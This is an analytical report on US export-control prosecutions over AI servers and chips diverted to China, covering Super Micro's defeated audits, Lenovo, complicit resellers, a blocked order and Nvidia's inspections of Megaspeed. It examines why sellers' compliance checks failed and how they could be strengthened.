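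If $510 million worth of servers moved in about three weeks, that is roughly $24 million a day. Super Micro's next audit took place in August, about three months later. Even a perfect inspection then would have been too late to keep those servers out of China and could only have stopped later orders.

### The August 2025 audit

The second audit was more rigorous than the first. Prosecutors say that Sun and Chang filled Company-1's rented warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas in Super Micro boxes, because the real machines had already gone to China. Sun allegedly estimated that the staging would take about 100 people. According to the indictment, Super Micro's compliance employee was off-site during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense.

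Sun then texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to prosecutors, Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days. It is unclear who counted the units if the compliance employee was elsewhere.

Counting boxes and labels shows that the right number of objects with the right markings were in a building on a particular day, but not that the objects are computers. Physical inspection is much harder to cheat than paperwork only if the inspector checks that the servers work. At $227,000 each, the average in the smuggling order mentioned earlier, 2,107 real servers would have cost about $480 million, while replicas and a hundred temporary workers cost a tiny fraction of that.

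The auditors could find something odd without opening a box. Company-1 had supposedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers, which lose value quickly, and was keeping them in warehouses. There can be innocent reasons for this, such as a delayed data centre. But Company-1's leases were supposed to show that it had the space to run them, so an auditor could have asked when the servers would be switched on and visited the building.

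This audit may have done more harm than no audit. The compliance team had an unanswered question about a customer, and the audit gave anyone who wanted to release further shipments a completed inspection to cite.

### The federal inspection

In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, an end-use check made after delivery. Prosecutors say warehouse surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing some of the same replicas for the visit and moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them. During the inspection Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions.

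The officer was more independent than Super Micro's employees, because BIS had no revenue to lose and neither Liaw nor Chang could overrule its officer or choose a different one. But the visit apparently took place at a site that Company-1 controlled, with hardware that it had laid out and a member of the alleged conspiracy there to explain it. An inspector's independence from the seller does not help much if the inspector looks at the same stickers as the seller's employees.

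Many retellings overstate how certain it is that the officer was fooled. In their announcement, prosecutors said only that the replicas were part of "an attempt to pass" the inspection. The chief executive went further in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026), writing that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". Prosecutors filed a sealed indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the visit, and had the warehouse footage by the time they announced the charges.

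### Did the team fail to see, or fail to stop?

If the indictment is accurate, Super Micro's compliance team did not discover the diversion but noticed enough to hold shipments and order audits. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, was therefore only half right when he told Gerut that the scheme was sophisticated and apparently "was not detected by the compliance function". Some of the checks were failures of detection, because the checkers could not tell what was true, while others were failures of authority, because people with more power, or a stake in the sale, could decide how the check was done or whether it counted.

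| Check | Main failure, if the allegations are true | What would have made it harder to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Holds on shipments | Authority: insiders had them lifted | Release only by someone whom the sales executives cannot pressure, with written reasons |
| Company audit, late 2024 | Authority: Chang arranged the auditor | Compliance staff choose the auditor and keep the choice from the sales office |
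| Board-led review, 2024 | Detection: few transactions, and a test of legality at shipment | A sample that includes the fastest-growing buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion, traced to where the servers run |
| Company audit, August 2025 | Detection: replicas passed for servers, with the employee away | At least two inspectors, and machines switched on and tested |
| Federal inspection, December 2025 | Detection: the same replicas, and a false identity | The same tests, and proof of who is answering the questions |

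The failures of authority probably did more harm. The holds were the only check in the table that could have kept servers from leaving, and they could work without anyone discovering wrongdoing. If the team had been able to keep them in place until somebody saw a running data centre, Company-1 would have had to produce one, and an audit of replicas would not have been enough.

It is also reasonable to argue the opposite, that the compliance team lacked authority partly because its evidence was weak. No company can hold the orders of one of its biggest customers forever on a suspicion, and a founder who asks "what exactly is wrong with them?" is entitled to an answer. The team did not have a good one, because the leases and the customer's replies appeared to be in order. On this view, a stronger veto would only have delayed the sales, because the staff needed better detection to have grounds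 for refusing them.

Still, the conflict of interest was easier to fix than the failure to detect deception. A company can keep a sales manager from arranging the auditor of his own account with a rule and someone willing to enforce it, but detecting a well-financed deception takes technical skill, travel and sometimes luck. Even the August audit, mainly a detection failure, would have been harder to stage in front of an employee at the warehouse.

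### Where the cases stand

Sun pleaded guilty in federal court in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. The charges announced in March did not include the obstruction count. The report dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, while the March announcement described purchases in 2024 and 2025. If the earlier date is right, the scheme began before Liaw returned to the board.

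Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. That is about six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin. Courts often sentence a cooperating defendant after the trial at which he testifies, but neither report mentions a cooperation agreement.

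Sun's plea settles his guilt on those counts, and he has admitted helping to divert servers to China. The plea does not prove every allegation in the indictment, and prosecutors in a US trial cannot use one defendant's plea as evidence that another is guilty. A conspiracy needs at least two people, but Liaw can argue that he was not one of them, or that he believed Company-1 was a real customer.

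Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The delay followed a June hearing at which his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a federal grand jury subpoena and argued that the documents it produced could matter to the defence. Chang, a citizen of Taiwan, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had still not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty.

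Super Micro is not a defendant in the criminal case, but it still faces legal scrutiny. The grand jury subpoena covered documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, has demanded records on Super Micro's customers, including Company-1. In a separate investigation into diverted servers, Taiwanese authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning. The company denied that its office there had been raided and said it was cooperating, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). It also said that it was not a target of that investigation and had suspended the employees concerned, according to Chen's *Supermicro* (2026) in the trade paper DigiTimes. Investors are also suing the company and some of its executives.

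Super Micro's legal exposure depends largely on whose knowledge counts as its own. If Company-1 was not headquartered in China or another embargoed country, Super Micro may have needed no licence to sell to it, and its liability would then depend on whether it knew of the planned diversion. Liaw was a director, so BIS could try to attribute whatever he knew to the company. The maximum civil penalty on the $510 million alone would be about $1 billion. BIS has not announced any such case.

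### The company's account

Super Micro has consistently said since the indictment that three individuals broke its rules and deceived it. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and dismissed Sun on the day prosecutors announced the charges. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. In his letter, Liang called the company a victim and said it maintained "a robust compliance program".

Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, then led an investigation with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the forensic accountants AlixPartners. Angel, a former audit partner at Deloitte, had joined the board in 2025, after the first review. Liu, who chairs the audit committee, had been a director since 2019. Supermicro (2026) announced the results on 20 August. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers who bought restricted products. They found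 no evidence that "any current member of senior management" had known of the alleged scheme. They also did not find that the company had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". They concluded that compliance staff had acted in good faith, with the support of management.

These findings may all be true, but they are narrower than they sound. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was in senior management until March. The statement about direct sales to known restricted parties does not cover the alleged offence, which was an indirect sale through a firm meant to look harmless. The conclusion that management supported the compliance staff is hard to reconcile with the allegation that a senior vice president pressured them, unless "management" excludes that executive.

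The company dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct. It did not list compliance among the departments affected, and it did not explain how the finding of good faith fits with the "friendly" auditor or the employee who attended the entertainment. Mark Newman, an analyst at Bernstein, told Gerut that the company had basically said "nothing to see here". The board adopted all the investigators' recommendations, but the announcement did not list them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would keep a hold in place when an executive wants it lifted.

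Super Micro made DeAnna Luna acting chief compliance officer the day after the arrests and later made the appointment permanent. She had worked on trade compliance at Intel and Teledyne, and the company advertised several more compliance jobs, according to the National Law Review. Luna is outside the sales hierarchy and reports to the general counsel, Yitai Hu, but Hu reports to Liang, who is responsible for the company's revenue.

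Hu and Luna also led an internal review of the trade compliance programme, and the findings went directly to the independent directors. Luna has been vice president for trade and sanctions compliance since 2024, and nobody has accused her of wrongdoing. She probably knows better than any outsider where the holds failed, but she was helping to lead a review of a programme in which she had held a senior post.

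The company has been slow to act on this kind of advice before. The committee behind the 2024 review recommended appointing a chief compliance officer and replacing the chief financial officer "immediately" (Fortune, 2026). The finance job has little to do with export screening, but Super Micro did not fill it until October 2026, 22 months later, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026).

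### The Iran case

Super Micro had broken export law before, by a similar route. On six occasions between September 2001 and March 2003, it sent servers, motherboards and computer cases to Iran through a distributor in Dubai without the required licences. BIS alleged that a senior sales director knew or should have known about the embargo, and that the company had told the government in its export filings that no licence was necessary.

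In 2006 the company pleaded guilty in federal court and paid a $150,000 fine. It paid another $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury Department to settle parallel cases, for a total of about $455,000. The Treasury noted that Super Micro had not disclosed the violation voluntarily. None of the three founders was charged or named in the case. The sentencing memo described the fines as enough to deter other companies from similar crimes, Gerut reports.

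In both cases a distributor or customer in a permitted country linked Super Micro to a forbidden market, and people on the sales side were accused of knowing where the goods were going. The important difference is that Super Micro had no in-house export control programme until the Iran investigation, when it set one up before the government formally brought charges. By 2024 it had a programme whose staff could hold a shipment and send an auditor abroad, but prosecutors say that a director and a sales manager got around both checks.

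## What did the checks of other sellers and distributors miss?

Super Micro's compliance team suspected its customer, but in most of the other AI chip cases that US prosecutors have made public, the seller's check raised no suspicion. Lenovo supplied a buyer who lied about where the chips were going and has since pleaded guilty. Prosecutors say the owners of two smaller American resellers took part in the smuggling themselves. In one case, two companies asked questions, and the deal fell through. Apart from the Lenovo case, the accounts of these AI chip cases rest mainly on allegations.

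### A sale that looked domestic

Alan Hao Hsu ran Hao Global, a shell company in Sugar Land, Texas, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). In October 2025, he and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's announcement of the Operation Gatekeeper investigation, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

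The Wire China reports that the seller was Lenovo. Hsu first agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for about $160 million, nearly 1% of the 2025 revenue of the Lenovo division that supplies such equipment. Hao Global eventually bought at least $60 million worth, according to a sworn statement by BIS agent Fox (2025) in *Criminal Complaint*.

In the first purchase, made in October 2024, Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo's US compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the chips from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, and they reached Hong Kong via New York and Singapore.

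Because the stated end user was American, Lenovo appeared to have no export to screen, so it did not have to consider a licence, file an export record or apply the rules about destination countries. Its check therefore depended on what Hsu said. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The court documents give no indication that Lenovo took part in the scheme, and prosecutors have not charged it.

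In January 2025 Hsu ordered another 300 baseboards for $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, although the chips were for Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount. Lenovo would have seen only Hsu's payment. If it had asked how Hao Global could finance $55.6 million of hardware, Hsu would have had to reveal his backer or make up a false one.

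Lenovo could also have asked who would install the baseboards and where. A baseboard does nothing until someone installs it in a server with processors, power and cooling, and a shell company has no workshop for that. As a server maker, Lenovo was well placed to ask, but it is unclear whether it did.

BIS agents stopped the first instalment of 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February. The shipping information was incorrect and misclassified, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. Hsu then switched to a route through warehouses around New York, and on 14 March he scheduled another pickup at his supplier's distribution centre. Lenovo may not have known about the seizure, which is about as strong a red flag as a seller can get. If BIS kept it secret to protect its investigation, the compliance team had no new reason to stop.

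Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) says companies should identify the end user even when the buyer is American, and should consider asking for end-use certificates. Identifying the end user is the better advice, because a false certificate makes prosecution easier but doesn't keep the chips in the country. Hsu had already given Lenovo a false end user, and he would presumably have signed a certificate repeating it.

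A seller can afford a site visit for an order this large. If sending an engineer to Thailand cost $10,000, that would be about 0.02% of the value of Hsu's second order. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the verification guide discussed earlier, told The Wire China that the question for a company like Lenovo is whether it should have done better due diligence. The law probably did not require a visit unless Lenovo had noticed a red flag, but an order of this size from a little-known company is a good reason to make one.

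Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities and could receive a reduced sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court had set his sentencing for February 2026.

### Paperwork made to order

Operation Gatekeeper also led to charges against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company. Gong allegedly directed workers who covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Yuan allegedly helped a group connected to Fortune Global try to recover chips that BIS had detained. Both men have pleaded not guilty.

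The false labels could mislead a customs officer, but the seller had finished its check by then. The complaint against Yuan is more useful for understanding sellers' checks, because it quotes the alleged conspirators discussing which documents would hold up in an investigation. In May 2025 BIS detained about $30 million of equipment at a New Jersey warehouse. According to Fox, the group then debated which company to present as the owner.

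A planning document in their group chat warned that one candidate, a company registered in Colorado, was a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS". It suggested building the company a simple website and listed contracts, purchase orders and invoices that still had to be filled in. Another participant proposed wording for the end-user forms, with stated purposes including research on electric vehicles, education and healthcare.

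A seller's KYC file typically contains only a website, a purchase order and a statement of use. If the messages are genuine, the group expected to produce all three after the fact and worried more about records it did not control. The planning document warned that BIS might retrieve a Singapore company's bank transfers, and Yuan said in a voice message that the dates on some papers were wrong and that any manipulation would be obvious. A compliance team could exploit these weaknesses by asking for proof of where the money came from and comparing the dates on documents from different sources.

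BIS agents also visited the Colorado address of a second company, which appeared on export filings for shipments to Canada. They found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. A seller could have made the same visit, but only if it knew the company existed. Even a diligent seller might not have known, because the company's name might have first appeared in the paperwork after the seller handed over the goods.

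The New Jersey warehouse contained equipment from more than one source. Agents found an invoice for 100 H200 chips that listed an Australian company as the buyer and Australia as the destination. Two other documents listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller. A Singapore company had also bought 85 older A100 chips from that retailer and signed the end-user certificates. Agents tracked those chips from Yuan's office to a shipment bound for Taiwan. The complaint does not accuse the retailer of anything, and these documents alone are not enough to show whether it was a victim, careless or complicit.

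No seller is known to have raised the alarm. According to Fox, agents learned of the New Jersey pallets on 10 May, when they interviewed a representative of the logistics company storing them, and an undercover agent watched the relabelling two days later. The two defendants' trial has probably been delayed, since a Houston judge postponed the trial in an Nvidia smuggling case in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

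### Resellers accused of taking part

In November 2025 prosecutors announced charges against four men over shipments to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors allege that two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used Janford Realtor, a Florida company, as a front to buy Nvidia chips. Despite its name, Janford never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The other two men charged were Jing Chen, an alleged associate of Ho and Li, and Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied chips for the scheme.

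An honest distributor would have asked why an estate agency needed AI chips. But *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that the indictment describes Raymond as the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products. If the charges are true, the person with the final say over whether to refuse the order was helping to smuggle the chips, so better training or a longer questionnaire would have made no difference.

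Prosecutors say that 400 A100 chips reached China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two more shipments, involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. The front also bought from at least one other American company, which the indictment does not name, according to Gerut. That company may have been deceived in the usual way.

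The case against Greg Lui is similar but much larger. Federal agents arrested Lui, who owned EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced three counts against him. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he and others bought restricted servers through EarthMade, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore and re-exported them to China, using false documents that named permissible end users.

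EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Shipping companies move servers for others and have little use for that many of their own, so an honest reseller would have had to ask whose money it was. But this red flag, the clearest one, was visible mainly to the man accused of the crime, because EarthMade's supplier would have seen a payment from an established Californian reseller.

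In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say one of his partners in the scheme later told an official in Malaysia that a Chinese buyer had received them. Prosecutors have not named the manufacturer. Kovar notes that EarthMade's website mostly offers Super Micro machines, but that does not establish who made these servers.

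When a reseller is dishonest, its supplier's check is the last one that can be trusted. Suppliers tend to vet a reseller when they take it on and then trust it to vet its customers. To catch an owner who is involved in the scheme, they would have to occasionally confirm for themselves that some of the reseller's customers exist and have the machines.

### The order that two companies questioned

The $170 million order that a seller's controls stopped is the best evidence that self-policing can work. Prosecutors accuse Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng of placing it with a California hardware company in October 2023, in the name of a Thai company. English signed a certificate saying the servers were not going to China.

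The seller kept checking after it had the certificate. In January 2024, English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about an upcoming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The following month, the chip designer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale did not go ahead, even though English had already paid more than $20 million towards it.

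Part of this was luck, because a more careful group would have kept Zheng out of the emails. But the chip designer also looked for evidence that the customer was real and counted a lack of it against the sale, so its check did not depend on that mistake. Lenovo, by contrast, reportedly accepted the customer's story unless something contradicted it.

The group had apparently prepared for the weaker kind of check. In a June 2023 chat, Kelly wrote that the other side wanted details about English's company, its customers and its revenue, and pointed out that a competitor had a nice website and published earnings reports. English allegedly replied that he had faked such material weeks earlier.

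In April 2024 English went back to the same seller with a second Thai company and an order for 500 servers. That deal failed too, and prosecutors have not explained why. A compliance team that screens only company names could miss a returning customer, so it should also keep a record of the people behind refused orders.

In March 2026 the three men faced criminal complaints rather than an indictment, and prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges, Gerut reported. The complaints came more than two years after the seller questioned the order. The rules would not have required the seller to warn other sellers during that time.

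### Deceived or complicit?

Hsu's admissions support Lenovo's claim that it was deceived, and a deceived seller needs better ways to find out the truth. If prosecutors prove the charges against Raymond and Lui, their companies would be complicit, and a complicit seller needs somebody outside the company to check it.

A large company can be both the victim of a deception and responsible for it. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design tools, agreed in 2025 to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese university on the Entity List. Staff at its Chinese subsidiary had hidden from colleagues, including export compliance personnel, that a front company was buying for the university, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 Million Penalty for Illegal Exports*. The arrangement lasted more than six years. Cadence was still guilty because the people deceiving its compliance staff also worked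 for it. Prosecutors allege a similar deception inside Super Micro.

| Seller | Check used | What it relied on | How the failure came to light | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | Compliance team learned the stated end user | Hsu's word | BIS stopped a shipment in Atlanta; information about a warehouse exposed the wider network | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; prosecutors have not charged Lenovo |
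| Massachusetts retailer | End-user certificates, apparently | A Singapore company's signature | An employee of Yuan's company told agents about the chips | Yuan pleaded not guilty; the complaint does not accuse the retailer |
| Raymond's company | None that could overrule its owner | The owner's honesty | Not public | Prosecutors charged Raymond and three others in November 2025 |
| Californian hardware company | Compliance review, then the chip designer's attempt to verify the customer | Email contacts and a search for the end user | The checks worked and the sale failed | Complaints against English, Kelly and Zheng in March 2026 |
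| EarthMade | None that could overrule its owner | The owner's honesty | Not public | A grand jury indicted Lui in September 2026 |
| Cadence | Internal export compliance | What the Chinese subsidiary disclosed | Not public | The company agreed to plead guilty in 2025 |

Some of these cases have probably progressed. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence across five prosecutions, which appear to be the four AI chip cases here and the Super Micro case. It does not link the judgments or the ruling to particular defendants.

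False papers naming Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore would be less useful today, because in November 2026 BIS added all three to the countries for which exports need a licence. A smuggler would now have to deceive BIS as well as the seller. But the new rule would not have covered Hsu's first purchase, which had an American end user, and the Gatekeeper papers also named Canada, Germany and Taiwan. EconoTimes reports that buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, which makes a convincing American front company more useful to a smuggler.

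### Ordinary chips in Russian weapons

In September 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on four American chipmakers, AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose products had been found in Russian weapons. The subcommittee's criticism of chip companies' distributor audits, described earlier, matters more for these chips than for AI servers. AI servers are expensive enough for a seller to investigate each large buyer, but most chips are too cheap for that, so auditing the distributor is often the only practical way to check the final buyers.

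The chip industry sells nearly a trillion chips a year, and AI processors are a small share of them. Gerut reports that a Ukrainian government agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72% of them to the United States. The subcommittee found that American technology often reached Russia through Chinese smuggling networks. No compliance team could visit everyone who buys a microcontroller, so a thorough audit would have to follow a sample of a distributor's sales to the customer.

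Asking distributors' customers for statements is cheaper, but it has the same weakness as Hsu's assurances. An Armenian man named Kirakosyan pleaded guilty after posing as the buyer of American goods that were going to Russia. When the American companies asked him for end-user statements, he did not give them truthful information, according to the Department of Justice's *Armenian Man Pleads Guilty*.

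Investigators of Russian weapons can recover a chip from a missile and ask the manufacturer to trace it, whereas an AI server running in a Chinese data centre leaves no wreckage to recover. A recovered chip's markings can often identify its production batch and perhaps the distributor that bought it, but tracing it further depends on the distributor's records. Tracing is useful only if the manufacturer has staff to answer such requests and acts on what they find, for instance by cutting off a distributor whose parts keep appearing.

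Ukrainians injured in Russian attacks have since sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas, alleging that they let components reach the wrong hands. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not make the sales themselves. Mouser denies the allegations and says it is committed to complying with export controls, Gerut reports. The argument about who made the sales may be legally sound, but it gives chipmakers another reason not to ask about their distributors' customers.

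### What the prosecuted cases leave out

The public record leaves out orders that sellers refused and diversions that no one discovered, so sellers' checks may fail much more or less often than these cases suggest.

Suppose front companies place 100 orders, and investigators uncover four that sellers shipped and one that sellers refused. The public sees four failures and one success, whether sellers refused 80 of the orders or only 20. The five AI chip prosecutions have this pattern, with English's failed orders as the one success, so they are equally consistent with sellers stopping 80% of front-company orders and with sellers stopping 20%.

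The cases also probably underrepresent foreign resellers who operate entirely outside the United States. Hsu, Gong, Yuan, Lui and the four men in the Florida case all operated in the United States, where American agents can search a warehouse and make an arrest. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that this scheme ran through a country where law enforcement is much more active.

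Prosecutors also tend to catch people who write things down. The complaint includes a March 2024 conversation in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message to potential partners, then assured him that nobody could use their conversation as evidence. Smugglers who leave fewer written records may be getting past the same compliance teams without being prosecuted.

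The record is also old. English placed his order in October 2023, and Lui's alleged scheme ended in 2024. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most such investigations take years, so today's indictments are evidence about checks made two or three years ago. Both sellers and the people trying to deceive them may have improved since then.

The New Jersey warehouse is a little more informative than an ordinary prosecution, because agents seized whatever was there. They were investigating one network and found equipment that appeared to come from several sellers. This fits the view of Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who is quoted in CyberScoop calling the smuggling of cutting-edge chips "widespread". But it was only one building, and agents knew about it because somebody had told them. To measure how often sellers' checks fail, BIS would need to inspect a random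 sample of completed sales and require sellers to report the orders they refuse.

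## Have Nvidia's own checks and reforms worked?

Nvidia sends its own staff to inspect some of the data centres that use its chips. The largest known test of those inspections is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, mostly through server makers. In November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's chips were where they should be. In December 2026 US prosecutors alleged that three men had diverted servers with Nvidia chips to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

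Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Nvidia, and nobody has shown publicly how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China. But Nvidia's published findings do not account for everything Megaspeed imported, and new deliveries continued after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it.

### Who was the customer?

Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Tom's Hardware. Its head, Alice Huang, was little known in the AI and hardware industries. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By mid-2024 she had committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips within a year.

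A short business history is one of BIS's red flags, and an order of that size makes it more serious. Megaspeed's Chinese origin also raised the question of who owned it, because sales to a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence. Thairath Online reports that Nvidia said Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. But C4ADS (2026), a study by a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records, described a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

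Both could be right, since a Singaporean shareholder can have Chinese backers, and a tie need not amount to ownership. C4ADS gave sellers a good reason to investigate further but did not establish that Megaspeed needed a licence.

It was also hard to tell who ran Megaspeed. According to Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, Alice Huang's career matches that of "Owner-1", an executive described in the December indictment. Owner-1 stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but allegedly kept a leadership role. US officials called Huang the chief executive when they described interviewing her in June 2025. Yet Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official in 2026 that she was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. A compliance team that screened only the current managing director could have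 missed her.

### What Nvidia inspected

Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS. In December 2025, Bloomberg counted about 136,000 chips in trade records, as reported by Crypto News Navigator. More than half were Blackwells, a newer generation than the H100 and H200. But when Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwells, which left roughly 60,000 somewhere else.

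Nvidia said the rest were in storage. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the amount there matched the amount unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses, again without giving a total.

A delayed data centre could explain some of the storage, but most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier. Nvidia could have made its explanation much more convincing by publishing the warehouse count.

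*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found further problems a year later. The count Nvidia had given US officials of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. At the average value of Megaspeed's imports, about $34,000 a chip, the uncounted chips would be worth $1.7 billion. Nvidia had also told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on those two.

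Those operators might have been hosting the machines under another company's name, or the machines might have moved. If neither is true, Nvidia gave the US government a wrong list of the places it had inspected.

### Why a matching count can be wrong

This kind of inspection compares the chips inspectors find with the chips the customer bought. Suppose a customer buys 100,000 chips, but the seller's records show only 50,000. Inspectors who find 50,000 will report that everything is in order, even though the other 50,000 are unaccounted for.

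Nvidia's records were probably incomplete because server makers sold Megaspeed most of its machines. Purchases through front companies would be even harder to count. According to Farrell, prosecutors allege that Wally Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed. The server maker's records could list the Japanese company as the customer, so even an honest report to Nvidia would leave those servers out of Megaspeed's total.

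Inspectors can also count the same servers twice. If they visit one warehouse on Monday and another on Thursday, the customer can move the servers in between. Checking serial numbers would expose this, provided the numbers come from the machines and not from stickers, because servers can be relabelled, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. Inspectors also have to look inside the boxes. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had been "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect some boxes (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*).

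A customer's electricity supply gives a rough check on how many chips it can run, without anyone inspecting boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed's largest landlord ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of its capacity to another tenant. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that capacity could power around 46,000 chips, or a third of the 136,000. Megaspeed had other sites, so the remaining two thirds were not necessarily missing. A seller could do this calculation before shipping, using the customer's electricity contracts, and ask where the rest of the chips would run.

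Teter indicated to Congress that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwells as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). For a customer with tens of thousands of chips, 50 is less than 0.1%, and a few unreadable labels could explain it. But C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months. With a tolerance that seems reasonable for one large customer, a seller could therefore miss almost as many chips as C4ADS found at all those institutions combined.

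Even a perfect count of the chips would not show who was using them, because a customer in China can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet. Nvidia said that export rules permitted Megaspeed's cloud services. That may well have been correct at the time, but it does not show where the chips were.

### What outsiders have and have not established

C4ADS's clearest signs of chips reaching China come from cases other than Megaspeed, where its evidence concerns who owns the company and not where the chips went. Besides the universities' purchases, worth $1.7 million, it identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together these are worth about 0.3% as much as Megaspeed's imports. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only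 chips named in the available documents.

Bloomberg's 2025 investigation found that Megaspeed had imported more chips than anyone could locate in data centres. Thairath Online notes that the investigation did not find clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

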